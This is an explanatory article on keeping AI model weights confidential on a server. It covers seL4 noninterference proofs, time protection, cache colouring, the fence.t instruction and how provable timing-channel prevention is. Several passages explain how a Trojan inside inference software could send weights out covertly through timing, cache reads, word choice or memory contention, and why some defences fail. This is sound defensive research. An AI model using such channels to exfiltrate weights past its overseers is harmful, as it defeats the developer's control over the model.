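# Timing and microarchitectural channels outside confidentiality proofs for model weights

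## What a confidentiality proof for model weights says and what it omits

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a developer that wants to keep control of it usually leaves the weights on its own machines and sends customers only the text the model generates. A *weight server* is a system that stores the weights and uses them to answer prompts, but is not meant to release them.

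Engineers can test a server that holds model weights for leaks, but a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. A confidentiality proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a program, that no action available to an attacker will reveal the secret through the values the system computes. Researchers have completed such proofs for the code of a real operating-system kernel. These proofs usually leave out the physical effects of computing, such as how long an operation takes, what it leaves in the processor's caches, and how much power it draws. These effects can depend on the secret, and an attacker may be able to measure them.

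How much an attacker can measure depends on where the attacker sits. A remote client sends prompts and sees the text that comes back and when each piece arrives. A co-tenant runs a program on the same machine, as cloud customers do, and can time that program's own work very precisely. Someone near the hardware with a probe or an antenna can record power draw and electromagnetic emissions. The most dangerous observer is probably the accomplice of a Trojan, a malicious component inside the server that can read the weights and tries to signal them to someone outside. The accomplice may be an ordinary client or co-tenant who knows what signal to wait for.

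### Comparing two runs

Confidentiality is awkward to define because a single run does not show whether a component has read a secret. Comparing component A's state before and after a step reveals whether A changed, but not what A learned about component B. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) explains the standard solution, which is to imagine a second run in which B's private state starts out different and check whether A ends up different as a result. Noninterference is the property that changing B's private state in this way never affects A's state.

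In symbols, let *w* be the weights, *x* the sequence of prompts that a client sends, and obs(*w*, *x*) everything that the formal model lets the attacker see. Plain noninterference is then:

> for all *w*, *w′* and *x*: obs(*w*, *x*) = obs(*w′*, *x*)

No useful weight server satisfies this, because the client sees the text and the text depends on the weights. The property has to make room for the one permitted release. Let out(*w*, *x*) be the released text. The output-relative form is:

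> for all *w*, *w′* and *x*: if out(*w*, *x*) = out(*w′*, *x*), then obs(*w*, *x*) = obs(*w′*, *x*)

If two sets of weights give the same answers to the same prompts, everything else the attacker sees must also be the same. In other words, someone with only the transcript of prompts and answers could reconstruct the attacker's entire view.

The sequence *x* ranges over sessions of every length, because comparing only the first nine answers would miss a difference between two sets of weights that first appears in the tenth. Language models' output is usually partly random, so both runs have to use the same random draws, from a source that the weights cannot influence.

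The output-relative form also permits a server that answers every prompt by printing its weights. The condition applies only when different weights give the same output, which never happens on such a server. A Trojan that hides the weights in its choice of words can satisfy the condition in the same way. A specification must therefore also require that the released text is exactly what the intended inference procedure computes from *w* and *x*. Even then, the theorem permits whatever correct answers reveal, for instance to a customer who trains an imitation model on them.

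### A server that skips zeros

Both definitions depend on obs, and whoever writes the formal model decides what goes into it. A toy server makes the consequences plain.

The server holds one secret weight, a whole number from 0 to 9. A client sends a number, and the server multiplies it by the weight and releases "yes" if the product exceeds 100 and "no" otherwise. A multiplication takes 4 cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). To save time, the server skips the multiplication when either factor is zero and takes 1 cycle instead.

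If the attacker sees only the answer, obs and out are the same, and the output-relative property holds trivially. If the attacker also sees the clock, obs is the answer together with its cycle count. When the client sends 5, a weight of 0 then gives ("no", 1) and a weight of 7 gives ("no", 4). The released answers agree but the observations differ, so the same program fails the property under this definition of obs.

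The leak grows with the number of weights. Suppose the server holds a thousand secret weights, multiplies each by the matching number in the client's list, and adds up the products. If the client sends a 5 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, the total is at most 45, so the answer is always "no" and the text carries no information. The running time, however, is 1,000 cycles if the first weight is zero and 1,003 if it is not. With a thousand such prompts, one per position, the client can locate every zero. Over a network, noise would hide a three-cycle difference in any single reply, but the client can repeat each request and average the times.

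Deleting the skip stops the leak only if the chip's multiplier circuit doesn't itself finish early on a zero. The source code doesn't show how the circuit behaves, so checking this requires information about the hardware, such as a leakage contract, which specifies the instruction-level events that may influence a processor's timing.

### Kinds of channel

The toy server leaks through a *timing channel*, which carries information in when something happens or how long it takes. A *storage channel* carries information in values that one party writes and another can read, such as those left in a register that the operating system does not clear before the next program runs.

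Channels also differ in whether the sender is willing. In a *side channel*, the victim does not cooperate, and the attacker can use only what the victim's ordinary work reveals. In a *covert channel*, a sender inside the system signals deliberately. The toy server as described is a side channel and reveals only which weights are zero. A Trojan inside it could send every weight in binary by taking 1 cycle for a 0 and 4 cycles for a 1. Covert channels are harder to defend against, and a proof that rules out a channel for a willing sender also rules it out for an unwilling one.

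Many timing channels use *microarchitectural state*, hardware state that affects speed but not computed results. The most familiar example is the cache, a small fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. Reading from the cache takes a few cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. A co-tenant can fill a shared cache with its own data, let the weight server run, and then time its own reads. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the server used.

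Branch predictors work on a similar principle. A processor predicts which way an "if" will go from what happened at earlier branches, and starts on the next instructions before the outcome is known. Branches run faster when the prediction is right, so when two programs share the predictor's tables, the speed of one program's branches can reveal which way the other's went.

A memory controller queues the requests that all cores and devices make to main memory. If the weight server is fetching a lot of data, a neighbouring program's requests wait longer. This delay, called contention, only requires the two programs to be running at the same time and doesn't depend on leftover state.

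### The 2013 seL4 proof

The strongest confidentiality proof for operating-system code is for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel, covering all 8,830 lines of its C code. They assumed that once the system has started, all user-level code is malicious and works together. They also assumed that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole machine and lacks only the private contents of other partitions, which are the groups of programs that the kernel isolates.

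The seL4 theorem proves a variant of intransitive noninterference. A policy lists which partitions may send information to which, and "intransitive" means that it can allow a flow from A to B and from B to C without allowing one directly from A to C. This suits a weight server in which the partition with the weights may write to a release gate, the gate may write to the network, and there is no other path. The theorem would then ensure that no flow within its scope bypasses the gate. It doesn't limit what passes through the gate, so a weight server still needs the output-relative clause.

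The formal statement again compares two runs, each *n* steps long. They start from reachable states that agree on the scheduler's private state, everything a partition *p* can observe, and everything observable by any partition that the policy lets influence *p* during those steps. After both runs, what *p* can observe must be identical. The team reduced this to a condition on single steps and proved it for a 4,970-line abstract specification of the kernel. An earlier proof of refinement, meaning that the specification allows everything the C code can do, then extended the result to the code. Refinement does not preserve every confidentiality property, but *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, had formulated this one so that it would be preserved.

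Work on the proof uncovered channels within its scope, some of which, according to Murray and colleagues, surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. One arose because seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it (a token that grants access) disappears. A partition that deleted its own capability could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel with a rule about how to set up the system. The scheduler needed new code because the original leaked information through its choice of what to run next, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*. The replacement gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed order.

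The 2013 proof for the kernel's C code assumes that the compiler and 450 lines of assembly code are correct, that the hardware matches its formal model, and that the boot code leaves the kernel in a proper initial state. It covers only one processor core. The system must also disable every interrupt except the timer's and do without direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor.

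Klein and colleagues have since replaced trust in the compiler with an automatic check of the compiled binary against the C code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists that result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the verification company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. That port had to deal with a storage channel. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, described floating-point state that the kernel loads into physical registers, whose contents may persist when the processor switches programs. On a server that does its arithmetic on the main processor, weights can pass through those registers.

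Heiser's *seL4* (2026) also reports that the verification still applies only to a single core, though work on a multicore arrangement is in progress. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a functional correctness proof but no confidentiality proof for 64-bit Intel-style processors. It also notes that no verified configuration accounts for the hardware that restricts which memory a device may reach. A typical AI server has many cores and accelerators that fetch data by direct memory access, so its operator could not simply cite the seL4 theorem even if timing were not a concern.

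Faults also turn up in what the proofs assume. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since that proof was finished in 2009, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the hardware assumptions. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for a more recent one, a potential kernel crash during cache maintenance. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the proofs and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

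### What the seL4 theorem covers of time

The proof does cover time in one coarse sense, which its authors call logical time. The kernel's formal model includes an endless stream of interrupt readings, some of which are timer ticks. Every partition is allowed to know where the ticks fall, so it can count them. The theorem shows that, for every possible stream, the tick count reveals nothing about another partition's secrets.

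The model treats the time between ticks differently. A long-running system call pauses now and then to check for interrupts. Each check moves the model one place along the stream, and the number of checks depends on the data the call is handling. In the team's first, fine-grained model, a partition that could see the current place in the stream might therefore have learned something about another partition's data. The team then merged everything a partition does between one tick and the next into a single large step because, they reasoned, no other partition runs until the next tick and so none can observe the steps in between. That is sound for one core with a fixed schedule, but a partition on a second core would be running between ticks and could observe those steps.

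The theorem does not cover real timing differences, and Murray and colleagues name several. A partition can start a system call just before its time slice ends. The kernel delays the timer interrupt while it handles the call, so the next partition starts late by an amount that the first can control. Shared caches and devices provide further channels, which Murray and colleagues say "certainly exist" in the kernel they verified. They left the remedies to those who deploy the system, since each remedy trades speed against leakage. Later research addresses this problem through time protection, which uses operating-system mechanisms to stop one domain's activity from affecting another domain's timing.

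The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel. The seL4 Foundation's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, adds, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

### Why a model without a clock cannot state the claim

Proving one more lemma about the same formal model cannot extend the proof to timing, because the lemma cannot be stated in that model.

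Suppose one version of the toy server takes 1 cycle for a zero, while another always takes 4. Both compute the same values in the same order. In a model whose states contain only memory, registers and a position in the interrupt stream, the two versions are identical, so any property written in that model holds for both or for neither. The model therefore cannot express the property "the running time does not depend on the weight", which is true only of the second version. Including the interrupt stream doesn't help, because the model fixes it in advance, regardless of how much work each step involves.

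Specifying only a range of durations, such as 1 to 4 cycles for a multiplication, does not prevent timing leaks either. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a specification allows a public variable to be set to either 0 or 1. A program that chooses the value by looking at a secret variable obeys the specification and leaks the secret. Similarly, the zero-skipping server obeys the 1-to-4-cycle rule while leaking secret information through its timing. For ordinary values, the seL4 team had to remove from the specification every open choice whose result a partition could see. Murray and colleagues estimate that making the specification more deterministic took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. A timing proof must likewise specify each duration as a deterministic function of information the observer is allowed to have.

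An upper limit on execution time isn't enough either. seL4 has a separate analysis of its worst-case execution time, which Heiser describes as sound and complete. But a limit of 4 cycles holds for the toy server whether or not it leaks, because a limit applies to each run separately, while confidentiality is a relation between two runs. A limit helps secrecy only if the system withholds the result until the limit has passed.

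The seL4 proofs connect to the instruction-set architecture, the description of a processor that programmers rely on. As Heiser points out, this description intentionally omits timing so that designers can build faster chips that run the same programs. Two chips that conform to it can therefore take different times to do the same multiplication. A proof about how many cycles an operation takes needs a description of the particular chip or a binding promise about how it behaves, unless the operating system can keep the timing differences from reaching an observer.

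## How an operating system can close timing channels

Mainstream operating systems provide memory protection, which stops one program from reading or writing another's memory. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) argued that operating systems should also provide time protection, which it defines as a set of mechanisms that together keep the activity of one security domain from affecting how fast another runs. The operating system applies these mechanisms to every program, whether or not the program cooperates. A weight server needs protection that does not depend on cooperation because its operator may be unable to rule out a Trojan in the inference software.

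The approach doesn't require knowing how long any instruction takes. Two domains can signal through a cache or a branch predictor only because they compete for it, so the operating system removes the competition. It gives each domain a separate part of any resource it can divide. If the domains have to take turns, it flushes the resource between turns, resetting it to a state that doesn't depend on what happened before. The time a flush takes can vary, so the operating system then pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time to start the next domain.

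### A switch between two domains

Suppose a weight server and another customer's program take turns on one processor core, 10 milliseconds at a time. While the server runs, it fills the core's private level-1 (L1) caches, which are the smallest and fastest. It also leaves traces in the branch predictors and in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small table of recently used address translations. On an unprotected system, the cache contents and these traces remain when the customer's program runs, so that program can learn about the server by timing its own operations.

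Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4. When the timer interrupt ends the server's turn, their kernel does the following:

1. It turns off the server's device interrupts.
2. It switches to a separate copy of the kernel that serves only the customer's program, and turns on that program's interrupts.
3. It flushes the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
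4. It reads the small amount of data that the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the cache whatever the server did.
5. It watches the cycle counter until a configured time has passed since the timer interrupt.
6. It sets the timer for the next turn and starts the customer's program.

The first two steps counter attacks that the team demonstrated. In one, a Trojan set a device timer to go off 3 to 7 milliseconds into the other program's turn, and the timing of the interrupt conveyed about 0.9 bits per turn. In another, two programs had separate parts of the cache but shared one kernel. The sender signalled by choosing which system call to make, and the receiver timed accesses to the part of the cache that the kernel used to handle it. The channel carried 395 bits per second. Giving each domain its own kernel copy reduced the leak below what the team's tool could measure.

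Padding is necessary because the duration of the flush can also leak information. When a program writes to memory, the new value may exist only in the L1 data cache, and the flush has to copy every such "dirty" line back. Suppose the flush takes 5 microseconds when the server has changed nothing and 20 when it has changed every line. A Trojan could then signal by choosing how many lines to change. If the kernel always waits until 60 microseconds after the interrupt, the customer's program starts at the same moment in both cases.

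The wait is counted from the timer interrupt, not the start of the flush, so it also hides the delay that a program causes by making a system call just before its turn ends. The configured time therefore has to cover the slowest system call as well as the slowest flush. Whoever configures the system has to supply this time, and a value that is too low reopens the channel.

### Cache colouring

The larger caches beyond L1 are slow to flush. On the x86 machine that Ge and colleagues tested, flushing every level of cache took up to 270 microseconds, and a program whose data had filled the cache then spent up to another 250 microseconds reloading it. Flushing also cannot help when two cores use the same cache simultaneously. The operating system can instead divide these caches between domains by choosing which memory each domain gets.

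A cache is divided into *sets*, and each memory address maps to one set. The test machine's level-2 (L2) cache held 256 KiB in 512 sets of 8 lines, with 64 bytes per line. The operating system allocates memory in 4 KiB pages of 64 lines each, and consecutive lines map to consecutive sets. Page 0 can therefore occupy only sets 0 to 63, page 1 only sets 64 to 127, and so on up to page 7. Page 8 starts again at set 0.

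The pages thus fall into eight groups, called colours, and pages of different colours never map to the same set. If the operating system gives the weight server only pages of colours 0 to 3 and the customer's program only pages of colours 4 to 7, neither can push the other's data out of this cache. In general, a cache of size *S* with *w* lines per set and pages of size *P* has *S*/(*wP*) colours, here 256/(8 × 4) = 8.

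Colouring fails for the L1 caches. Each one on this machine held 32 KiB with 8 lines per set, so the same formula gives 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour, because a single page covers every set. Processors also generally look up entries in on-core structures, such as the L1 caches and the TLB, by virtual address. Programs choose their own virtual addresses, and the operating system controls only the physical memory behind them. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) adds that on-core structures are so small that dividing them would usually slow programs unacceptably. The remaining option is to flush these structures.

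Colouring divides memory as well as the cache. With eight colours, each covers an eighth of the machine's memory, so a server whose weights fill three quarters of that memory needs six colours, and everything else must fit in the other two.

### What Ge and colleagues measured

For each hardware component, the team wrote a sender and a receiver that shared a core. The receiver filled the component with its own entries, the sender used an amount of it set by a secret number, and the receiver then timed its access to its own entries. The team estimated the mutual information *M* from many rounds. *M* is the average number of bits that one timing reveals about the secret. If a sender picks at random between two equally likely signals and the receiver can always tell them apart, *M* is 1 bit.

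Noise makes the estimate positive even when there is no channel. To allow for this, the team shuffled the timings to break any connection with the secrets, then recalculated *M*. They did this a hundred times to find *M*₀, the upper end of the 95 percent range for a system that leaks nothing. They counted a result above *M*₀ as a leak unless it was below 1 millibit (a thousandth of a bit), the limit of their tool.

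The processors were an Intel Haswell desktop chip and an older Arm Cortex-A9. The table gives the results in millibits. The branch target buffer stores where earlier branches jumped to, and the branch history buffer stores whether the processor took them.

| Machine | Component | *M*, unprotected | *M*, time protection | *M*₀, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
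| x86 | L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x86 | TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| x86 | Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x86 | Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| x86 | L2 cache | 2,700 | **50.5** | 3.7 |
| Arm | L1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm | L1 instruction cache | 2,500 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Arm | TLB | 600 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Arm | Branch target buffer | 7.5 | 62.2 | 73.5 |
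| Arm | Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

Only the x86 L2 channel clearly stayed open, even though the kernel had coloured that cache. The team traced most of the leak to the data prefetcher, a circuit that predicts from earlier accesses which data a program will need next and fetches it early. The team had no targeted way to reset the prefetcher. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the threshold of 4.1. The team suspected that the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which software cannot turn off. Flushing every level of cache with the data prefetcher off closed the channel, but each switch then took about 271 microseconds instead of 30.

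The Arm results seem to show no leaks, but some of the thresholds are high. The threshold for the branch target buffer was 73.5 millibits, so a real channel of several tens of millibits could go unnoticed. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that samples can never prove a leak absent. The Arm core was also an old design, and the team's earlier work had found that newer Arm cores, which execute instructions out of order, contained high-capacity channels that no available instruction could close.

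Without padding, the length of the flush on the Arm machine leaked 1.4 bits per turn. Padding it by waiting until 62.5 microseconds after the interrupt brought the leak below the threshold. The team also reproduced a known attack in which a program on one core recovers a decryption key by watching the cache it shares with another core. Colouring that cache hid all of the victim's activity from the attacker.

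The overhead was modest. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on either machine, or 0.3 percent of a 10-millisecond time slice. On Splash-2, a set of scientific computing programs, the total overhead with padding and half the cache colours averaged 3.4 percent on x86 and 1.1 percent on Arm, with worst cases of 11.1 and 7.1 percent. Ge and colleagues call these benchmarks "quite dated", and they are weak evidence of the overhead for a program that streams billions of weights through the cache.

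Most of the 30 microseconds on x86 was spent on a workaround. The processor had no instruction to flush only the L1 caches, so the kernel displaced their contents by reading through a buffer and following a long chain of jumps. This works only if the hardware replaces old cache lines as the programmers assume, and Intel doesn't document its replacement policy. The team estimated that the L1 flush would take well under a microsecond with proper instructions.

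Intel added some of the missing features. The tests already used its new controls for clearing branch predictors, introduced as a defence against the Spectre attacks, but its instruction to flush the L1 data cache came too late for the test machine. Heiser, Murray and Klein reported in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* (2020) that some processors still lacked that instruction, that there was no equivalent for the instruction cache, and that the branch controls did not remove every branch-predictor channel. They concluded that no existing processor allowed full time protection. Sison wrote in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (July 2026) that modern hardware still largely lacked at least some of the necessary features.

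### The fence.t instruction

RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may extend, so researchers at ETH Zürich and UNSW Sydney used it to add the missing support. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposes their instruction, fence.t ("temporal fence"). It clears only on-core state because the operating system can partition the rest.

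Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues then compared three ways of building it into CVA6, a simple open-source core. The first version flushed the obvious components, such as the L1 caches, TLBs and branch predictors. Tests revealed less obvious state that could also affect timing, including the random-number generator that selects which cache line to replace and the circuits that order competing memory requests. The second version reset those as well.

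Both versions rely on an engineer's list of everything that might leak. The third version, which the team preferred, clears every storage element in the core except those on a short list that programs need to continue correctly, such as the registers. If an engineer leaves something off this list, the mistake will probably crash a program rather than leave a channel that nobody notices.

The fence.t instruction also does the padding. Software writes a number of cycles into a special register, and fence.t does not finish until that many cycles after the timer interrupt. A switch takes about 3,000 extra cycles if the L1 data cache passes every write to memory immediately, because the cache then never holds dirty lines, and about 21,000 if it holds writes back. For a 1 GHz processor that switches domains a thousand times a second, Wistoff and colleagues put the overhead at 0.3 and 2.1 percent,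 respectively. The extra circuitry enlarged the design by 0.13 percent.

High-performance cores are harder to reset. They move the program's registers around within a larger pool of physical registers, and keep a table of where each one is. The table affects timing, so it has to be cleared, but clearing it loses the program's data. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, solved this on OpenC910, a commercial out-of-order core. Software saves the registers to memory, clears everything, and then loads the registers back. They had to add only one instruction to the processor, because the rest already existed.

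They padded each switch to 15,000 cycles. With a switch every 10 million cycles, Splash-2 programs ran 1.0 percent slower on average and at most 1.6 percent slower. Each padded switch takes only 0.15 percent of a turn, so most of the slowdown probably comes from restarting with empty caches. Leakage through the L1 data cache, the L1 instruction cache and the branch history table fell below the threshold. They claim to close all on-core channels but show measurements for only those three. In every experiment 15,000 cycles was long enough, but a security argument would need a bound that holds for every program.

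No mainstream server processor has fence.t. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* page reports that a RISC-V task group is considering it for the standard, and that the company PlanV will formally verify the hardware that implements the instruction.

### A last-level cache with adjustable partitions

Colouring divides the cache into a fixed number of equal-sized partitions at fixed positions. Cheshire, a RISC-V platform built around CVA6, has a dynamically partitionable last-level cache as well as fence.t. According to Sison, the operating system can set the size of each partition separately and flush one without flushing the others.

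Sison gives no measured overhead for this cache, but work on a different processor suggests how much the flexibility helps. *Citadel* (2023) presents a design for isolating sensitive programs that share memory with others. It compared ways of dividing a 1 MB last-level cache while running a cryptographic program. Equal fixed partitions slowed the program by 67.8 percent, while partitions sized to its needs slowed it by 0.08 percent. Changing the partition sizes took about 500,000 cycles, almost all of them for flushing, so an operating system could do this occasionally but not at every switch. Flushing a single set took about 93 cycles, which suggests that flushing a small partition could be fast enough to be practical.

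### Why one-way communication is hard

A weight server cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive prompts. A network-facing domain could write each prompt into memory that the weight domain can read but not write. Information should then flow only inwards, except for answers, which should leave only through the release gate.

The weight domain can still signal back through this memory by reading it. Each read brings part of the buffer into the cache and may push other lines out. When the network-facing domain next uses the buffer, it can tell from its own access times which parts the weight domain read. A Trojan could therefore send weights out by choosing which parts of the prompt to read, without passing them through the release gate. Colouring doesn't prevent this because both domains use the same memory, and so the same colour.

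Varun Sethu compared several remedies on seL4 in a 2025 undergraduate thesis at UNSW. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, presented the results at the seL4 Summit that September. The remedy that removed the channel gives each domain its own buffer and has the system copy the data between them during the switch, so the receiver never touches memory that the sender can time. Copying added an overhead of about 19 to 34 percent per page, roughly the worst-case time of the copy.

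Another option is to set aside some colours for shared memory only. This wastes space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours, and it confines the interference to those colours without removing it. The system still has to reset that part of the cache at each switch, and the processors in question have no instruction for doing so. Sethu tried "prefetching", in which the system reads the whole buffer to leave the cache in the same state every time. This method still leaked information when the buffer had more lines than a cache set can hold, because the hardware chooses which lines to discard seemingly at random. Sison adds that verifying the method is infeasible without knowing the processor's exact replacement policy.

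A hardware flush for a single partition avoids this problem, so the UNSW group has moved to the partitionable cache on Cheshire. In September 2026 the group was still adding the padding that the flush needs.

### What the original work excludes

Time protection stops one domain from affecting another's speed, but it does not make a domain's own work take constant time. If the weight server needs three turns on the processor to answer one prompt and five to answer another, whoever receives the answers can tell that the second took longer.

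The fixed schedule also reduces performance. Heiser and colleagues point out that under strict time slicing a device may have to wait tens to hundreds of milliseconds for its domain's turn, and that other domains cannot use the time one domain leaves idle. Their 2020 prototype also allowed only one thread per domain, far too few for a practical AI server.

The most serious exclusion concerns domains that run at the same time on different cores. The cores send memory requests over shared interconnects, so a Trojan can signal by varying how many requests it makes and therefore how much contention it causes. Flushing doesn't prevent this, so the operating system would have to guarantee each domain a share of the bandwidth. Intel offers a feature that limits each core's memory bandwidth, but only approximately, and Heiser and colleagues judge it too imprecise to stop a covert channel. Software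 could in principle give each core fixed time slots for using memory, but the researchers expect that this would cancel most of the benefit of having several cores.

They therefore require one of three assumptions: only one core runs while sensitive code is executing, all cores belong to the same domain at any given time, or deliberate leakage between cores doesn't matter. The last is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a Trojan could send the secret out over the network anyway. A weight server meant to confine a Trojan can't assume this. It would have to give the whole processor to one domain at a time, and would still face contention from any accelerator that shares its memory.

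## What has been proved about timing in seL4

Measurements can find a timing channel but cannot show that none is left, so the researchers behind time protection have been trying to prove that it works. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) argued that such a proof is feasible even though manufacturers do not specify how long instructions take, because the proof does not require exact times. The seL4 developers had at first thought it infeasible, as Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) recall in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*.

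### Turning a timing question into a storage question

Suppose domain A is running. Let *m* be the hardware state that can affect A's speed, which is everything on the core plus A's own part of the shared caches. When A executes an instruction *i*, the clock advances by *f*(*i*, *m*). Heiser and colleagues treat *f* as "deterministic yet unspecified", meaning that *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but the proof never uses its values.

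In two runs that differ only in another domain's secret, an instruction takes equally long if A executes it on the same data and *m* is the same. This holds whether a cached read takes 4 cycles and an uncached one 200, or 7 and 350, so the proof only has to show that *m* is the same in both runs. Whether it is depends on what the hardware stores, so the methods of the 2013 seL4 proof apply.

Heiser and colleagues sketch the argument for each kind of step A can take. An ordinary instruction uses only A's memory, so it touches only A's part of the cache and on-core state that the kernel flushed before A's turn. A system call also runs kernel code, but from A's own copy of the kernel. The few data items that all the copies share need a separate argument that the kernel always accesses them in the same way. A timer interrupt starts a switch to another domain, and padding makes the length of that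 switch constant. Checking the padding only requires comparing two clock readings.

The argument depends on six premises:

1. The model includes everything that affects speed. If it doesn't, *f* has an input that the proof fails to track. On a chip that slows down when it gets hot, for instance, a Trojan could signal by working hard. The theorem would still be true of the model, which has no temperature in it.
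2. The operating system can partition or reset all of this state. The x86 machine that Ge and colleagues tested failed here, because software could not reset its prefetchers.
3. The partitions and resets work as described. If a flush leaves one branch-predictor entry behind, *m* can differ between the two runs, and so can the time A's next branch takes.
4. The padding is long enough. The proof takes the padding time from a separate analysis. If a rare system call overruns it, the next domain starts late by an amount that may depend on a secret.
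5. Only one domain runs at a time. Another core, or a second hardware thread on the same core, could slow A down or change *m* in the middle of A's turn. The formal work therefore assumes a single core without hardware threads.
6. The kernel flushes and pads at every switch, and its own memory accesses stay inside the running domain's partition.

Only the last premise is about the kernel's code, so it is the only one that a proof about seL4 can establish.

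### Why the older property was not enough

*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) turned this outline into a precise property and a machine-checked theorem. Adding caches and a clock to the 2013 model would not have been enough. In that model, if the policy lets A send information to B, then B may learn anything that A can observe. Once the model includes A's caches and clock, B may learn about those too, so the property no longer forbids the timing channels it is supposed to exclude.

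In the earlier weight server example, a release gate sits between the weight domain and the network-facing domain. The older property also allows the gate to be affected by what the weight domain left in the cache. Even a trustworthy gate could then pass on the weight domain's signals without being programmed to, because its speed would depend on those cache contents and the network-facing domain could time it. Sison and colleagues describe the same problem with a web browser, an encryption server and a network interface. The alternative is to prove that secrets never affect the middle component's timing, which they say requires very sophisticated reasoning.

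Their property therefore distinguishes permitted from forbidden flows in both space and time. A policy specifies which memory contents A may send to B, and these never include A's caches or clock. The policy can also limit the permission to the moment when A makes a particular authorised system call, so that B may learn nothing from A at any other time.

The definition again compares two runs. Take any observer B and two reachable states *s* and *t*, and let *s′* and *t′* be the states after B's next step. Then:

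> if *s* and *t* agree on the schedule, on what the running domain may send to B, and on everything B can observe, then *s′* and *t′* agree on everything B can observe

While B is running, it can observe the exact time, all on-core state and its own part of the cache. While another domain is running, B can observe how far the schedule has progressed but not the exact time.

### What "observer-relative" means

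What counts as "B's next step" in the definition depends on the observer. Suppose that during one turn the weight domain computes an answer, sends it to the release gate, does more work, and then sends a status message to a logging domain. For the gate, the computation is one step and the arrival of the answer is the next. For the logging domain, everything before the status message is a single step, including the message to the gate.

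If the definition used the same steps for every observer, the logger could count the weight domain's steps and learn how much work it had done. Sison and colleagues avoid this by constructing a separate view of the system for each observer. Each view merges any consecutive steps that its observer is not allowed to tell apart.

The gate can detect that the weight domain has sent it a message, so a Trojan's choice to answer in this turn or the next is part of the permitted flow, which the theorem does not limit. To deal with such leaks, Heiser and colleagues propose delivering messages at predetermined times. The operating system can provide the mechanism, but the system's designer must choose the times, allowing for the computation's worst-case running time.

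### A theorem about a generic operating system

Sison and colleagues proved that their property holds for every possible observer in a generic model of an operating system. The model leaves the set of system calls open, along with the details of the processor and the worst-case duration of each operation. To apply the theorem to a real system, its designer has to do three things:

- prove that each system call passes information only through the permitted memory contents
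- prove, or have good reason to assume, that the hardware's partitioning and flushing work
- measure and bound the worst-case times

The proof takes about 7,900 lines in Isabelle/HOL, the proof-checking program that the seL4 team also uses. The theorem would apply to nothing if no system could meet all its requirements, so the researchers filled in the model with a simple pair of system calls for one-way messages and proved that it met the requirements.

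The model makes pessimistic assumptions about programs. The running domain can store any of its secrets in the on-core state, and the flush must remove them. The model makes less pessimistic assumptions about hardware, namely that programs influence hidden hardware state only by accessing memory addresses, and that separate devices do not communicate with each other. A network card that read directly from an accelerator's memory would violate the second assumption if the two devices belonged to different domains.

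### The addresses that the kernel touches

The generic theorem does not cover seL4's own code. To connect the two, Buckley and colleagues needed to know which memory the kernel accesses, since every access can change a cache. The exact sequence of accesses isn't available, because the compiler and then the processor may reorder them, and the cache's replacement policy affects which of them reach main memory. For the 2013 proof, the team had removed from the specification every open choice that a partition could observe. They could not do this for the processor's behaviour, because manufacturers deliberately leave it unspecified.

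Their solution is to replace the sequence with a set. The specification keeps a running record of every address that the kernel might have accessed since the last domain switch. Call this touched-address set *T*, and let *P* be the physical addresses in the running domain's partition. Apart from a small amount of shared kernel data, which they treat separately, the kernel must maintain:

> *T* ⊆ *P*

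In other words, every address that the kernel might touch belongs to the domain that is running.

*T* can be larger than necessary. If the kernel reads one field of an object, the specification adds the whole object to *T*. If the kernel uses one entry in a table, the specification may add every object in the table. The extra addresses do no harm as long as they also lie in *P*. This tolerance should help the result carry over from the specification to the C code, because code that touches only addresses the specification predicted also stays inside *P*.

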